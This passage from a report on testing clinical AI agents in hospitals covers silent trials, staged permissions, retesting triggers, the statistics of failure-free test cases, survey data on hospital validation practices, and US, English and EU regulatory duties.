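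In the **silent trial**, the agent now gets live data, but staff do not see its output. Youssef and colleagues suggest recording what the model would have said, comparing it with what happened to the patients, and using the new data to adjust the model. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) also argues for local evaluation of this general kind. The trial would show how often bedside results arrive late and how many cases the agent would hand to the night pharmacist. Hiding the output also prevents it from influencing the tests and treatments that researchers later use to judge it. Such influence is a problem in studies of sepsis models already in use.

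A silent trial is less informative for an agent than for a risk score, because the agent's actions are never carried out. Suppose the agent would have ordered 40 mmol of potassium at 8:00, but the doctor ordered 20 mmol at 9:00. The blood test at noon shows the effect of the doctor's dose, so the testers cannot learn how the agent would have followed up its own dose. They can restart the agent from the real record at each step and judge one decision at a time, but they will miss mistakes that build on each other.

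Before a silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the agent's output, the hospital also has to decide when someone will alert them to a finding. If the agent detects a potassium level that could stop a patient's heart and no doctor has reacted, a tester who is watching should phone the ward.

In the next stage, staff see the agent's draft orders and decide whether to sign them. This is the first stage that tests the hospital's own checks. A second clinician should review a sample of the signed orders and count the errors that got through. Staff may be unusually careful in the first weeks, so the hospital should repeat the count a few months later.

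**Wider permissions.** The hospital can then add one permission at a time. The potassium agent might first schedule repeat blood tests by itself, then order small doses during the day for patients with healthy kidneys. Managers should write down in advance what would make them withdraw a permission, such as one dangerous order. If they introduce the agent ward by ward in random order, they can also compare wards with and without it to learn whether patients do better, which they can't learn from the earlier stages.

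### When to test again

An agent already in use should also be tested when the work around it changes or when the vendor replaces its language model, which can happen without a change in the product's name. Most changes do not require repeating the whole sequence of tests.

| What has changed | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| The language model, its instructions or its tools | Replay past cases, then run a silent trial |
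| A protocol or the formulary | Replay the cases that the change affects |
| The EHR version or the laboratory's codes | Run a silent trial |
| The number of people who check the agent's work | Return to drafts and measure the errors they miss |
| The ward or specialty | Start from the comparison of procedures |
| How often staff edit drafts or the agent asks for help | Find the cause first, and meanwhile return to drafts |
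| Nothing obvious, but a year has passed | Replay recent cases |

The last row is there because slow changes may not set off any alarm. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, surgery had become safer and only 2.8% died, but the model predicted 7.6%. Its AUROC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed the growing overprediction.

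### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in n test cases. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

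p ≈ 3/n

After 30 cases without a failure, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as 10%. This upper bound falls to 1% after 300 cases without a failure and to 0.1% after 3,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 divided by the number of cases, so with one failure in 300 cases, the rate could be as high as 1.6%.

The rule works only if the test cases are a random sample of the cases the agent will handle. Cases that the testers wrote or altered are useful for finding faults but should be counted separately. The rule also gives an average over all patients. If only 15 of the 300 clean cases involved people on dialysis, the failure rate for dialysis patients could still be as high as 18%. And 300 orders for 20 patients are not 300 independent cases, because an agent that misreads one patient's record will probably misread it again the next day.

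The number of test cases needed becomes large when an agent works without review. In the enoxaparin example, Hospital A could drop its human checks without increasing harm only if the agent's error rate was at most 0.07%. The limit at Hospital B was 0.35%. To show that the agent met these limits, A would have to check about 4,300 cases without finding an error, and B about 860. If a pharmacist takes three minutes per order, that is 215 hours of work at A and 43 at B.

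Even a good agent would often fail this test. An agent with half the error rate that B can accept would complete 860 cases without a mistake only about 22% of the time. A fairer test would use more cases and allow a few failures. If the developer fixes a fault found during the test, the testers need new cases, because the agent has changed and its developer has seen the old ones.

This arithmetic is the best reason not to rely on local tests alone. A hospital that finds no errors in 300 cases cannot tell whether an agent makes a fatal error once in 1,000 orders or once in 100,000. Records from dozens of hospitals could show the difference. The hospital's own cases are more useful for checking the steps that depend on local rules, where failures are likely to be common enough to show up.

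### Who tests now

The best figures come from surveys of US hospitals, which cover the testing of prediction models but not agents. Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 survey in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. About 65% of hospitals used prediction models in their EHR, and 61% of those, or about 40% of all hospitals, had tested them for accuracy on their own data, according to MedTech Dive. Of the hospitals using models, 44% had checked for bias, meaning whether a model works worse for some groups of patients. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) also highlighted this gap between accuracy and bias testing.

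Testing had become more common by 2024. ASTP, the US health department's technology policy office, reports that 71% of hospitals with prediction models had tested all or most of them for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier. The equivalent share for bias rose from 44% to 57%. About 58% of these hospitals monitored all or most of their models after installing them.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey and reported slightly lower figures, with 66% testing for accuracy and 53% for bias. It also counted hospitals whose models were not part of the EHR, which may explain the difference. About 47% of hospitals consistently did all three kinds of check, and 33% did none consistently.

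These figures probably make hospitals' testing look better than it is. One person answered for each hospital, and "tested for accuracy" could mean a long silent trial or a quick look at 50 charts. In ASTP's data, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy.

Some hospitals that tested less adopted generative AI sooner. Of the hospitals that consistently did all three checks, 40% already used it in 2024 and another 40% planned to within a year. Of those that did only one, 61% already used it and 18% planned to. But hospitals that did none were the least likely to use it, at 28%, so the data don't show that less testing generally meant earlier adoption. Those hospitals may have had less money and fewer staff for both testing and adopting AI.

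### Small hospitals and shared testing

ASTP found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use prediction models and less likely to test the ones they had. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that a technology gap can become a gap in care for rural and independent hospitals serving vulnerable patients.

Testing an agent costs a small hospital more per patient. If the five stages take 400 hours of staff time in a hospital with 500 beds, they take roughly as long in one with 25, which has far fewer patients to spread the cost over. The small hospital may also have no statistician and only one pharmacist, who would have to check the agent's orders between other tasks.

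A small hospital may have too few cases for a test, even if it can afford one. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that testing a prediction model requires at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome. A hospital with 40,000 visits a year and a sepsis rate of 4% sees 100 sepsis patients in under a month. One with 2,000 visits a year and a rate of 1% would need five years, and the vendor would have replaced the model by then.

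Shared testing services could help with both problems. In 2023 Shah, John Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" in the medical journal *JAMA*. The proposal is compatible with Shah's doubts about wide validity, because a laboratory can test one product on many hospitals' records and report how much the results vary. It can also employ the statisticians that a small hospital lacks. A laboratory would have a conflict of interest if its owner also sold AI, so hospitals would need to know who pays for it.

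Testing in an outside laboratory won't show whether nurses at a particular hospital give potassium under a standing order. But a shared service can run its tests in each hospital's own EHR, as the Leapfrog Group already does with its test of drug alerts. A similar test for agents could provide 50 invented patients and instructions for adding local rules, and a remote expert could grade the results. This seems the most promising option for small hospitals, because it tests the local software without requiring hundreds of local patients.

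Small hospitals could also pool their results, with some care. If ten hospitals each test 30 cases without a failure, the 300 cases together suggest an average failure rate of at most 1%. But one of the ten could still have a failure rate of nearly 10%, because 30 cases are too few to rule that out. Pooling is safer if the hospitals share an EHR set-up and protocols, and each should still test its own exceptions.

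After installation, hospitals can share reports of errors. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, has extended its reporting network to errors that involve AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such a network may reveal a rare fault that no hospital would recognise alone, but it can't measure a failure rate because the total number of orders is unknown.

### Who is responsible in the United States

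The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates companies that make medical devices but does not generally tell hospitals how to test what they buy. Some clinical software isn't legally a device. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that such software does not have to meet the FDA's requirements before or after it goes on sale. Broadly, the exemption covers software that gives recommendations to a health professional, lets the professional check the basis for them, and does not analyse medical images or signals.

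The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency will now tolerate software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated 29 January and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Handler notes that looser oversight shifts more responsibility for safety to developers and health systems.

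A potassium agent that suggests a dose and shows the doctor the blood result and the protocol might qualify for the exemption. If it places the order itself, it would probably count as a device, because it is no longer just supporting a professional's decision. A hospital that widens an agent's permissions may therefore change the agent's legal status, and should ask the maker whether the product is authorised for that use.

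The FDA has not yet settled its approach to such agents. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026) and asked for comments on how to judge their risk, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper grades risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby whose members include device makers, supports this approach but wants changes. Both measures of risk depend partly on the hospital. The same agent acts more independently in a hospital that lets it place orders, and its errors are more serious where no pharmacist checks them.

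*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. The FDA plans to finalise its guidance on AI devices and draft advice on generative AI over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Hospitals that install agents before then will have to decide for themselves how much local testing is enough.

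Hospitals get their most direct advice from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a standards group. In joint guidance issued in September 2025, the two organizations told hospitals to have policies for local validation and monitoring, according to 24x7. CHAI has since published more detailed playbooks, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

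In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a certificate for hospitals that use AI responsibly. The certificate is voluntary and does not cover individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. HMH, a large New Jersey health system, was the first to earn it, Healthcare Dive reports. The certificate is some evidence that a hospital has a sensible process for testing agents, but not that a particular agent passed.

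### England and the European Union

England divides the work more clearly. The safety standard DCB0129 applies to organisations that make health software, and DCB0160 to those that deploy it. Both are mandatory for software in the National Health Service. Each organisation must keep a log of hazards, write a safety case that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable, and appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician.

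For the potassium agent, the maker's log might include the danger of acting on an old blood result, while the hospital's log would include the nurses' standing order, which the maker could not know about. A hospital that builds its own agent has to meet both standards. Dividing responsibility this way fits the evidence on transfer better than the American rules do, because it makes someone at the new site responsible for local hazards. But a hospital can fill in a hazard log without running any test cases, so the value of the standards depends on the evidence behind each safety case.

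The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Most AI that needs outside approval as a medical device counts as high-risk. A hospital that deploys such a system must follow the provider's instructions and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it and tell the provider if it appears dangerous. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

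The original law applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. The duties do not explicitly require a hospital to run a local test before use, although it would be hard to judge whether its data suit the system without one. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes its purpose, can also legally become its provider and take on the developer's much heavier duties. Adding a local protocol to the documents that an agent searches would probably not make the hospital a provider, but retraining the agent on local records might, as might letting it place orders when its maker intended it only to draft them.
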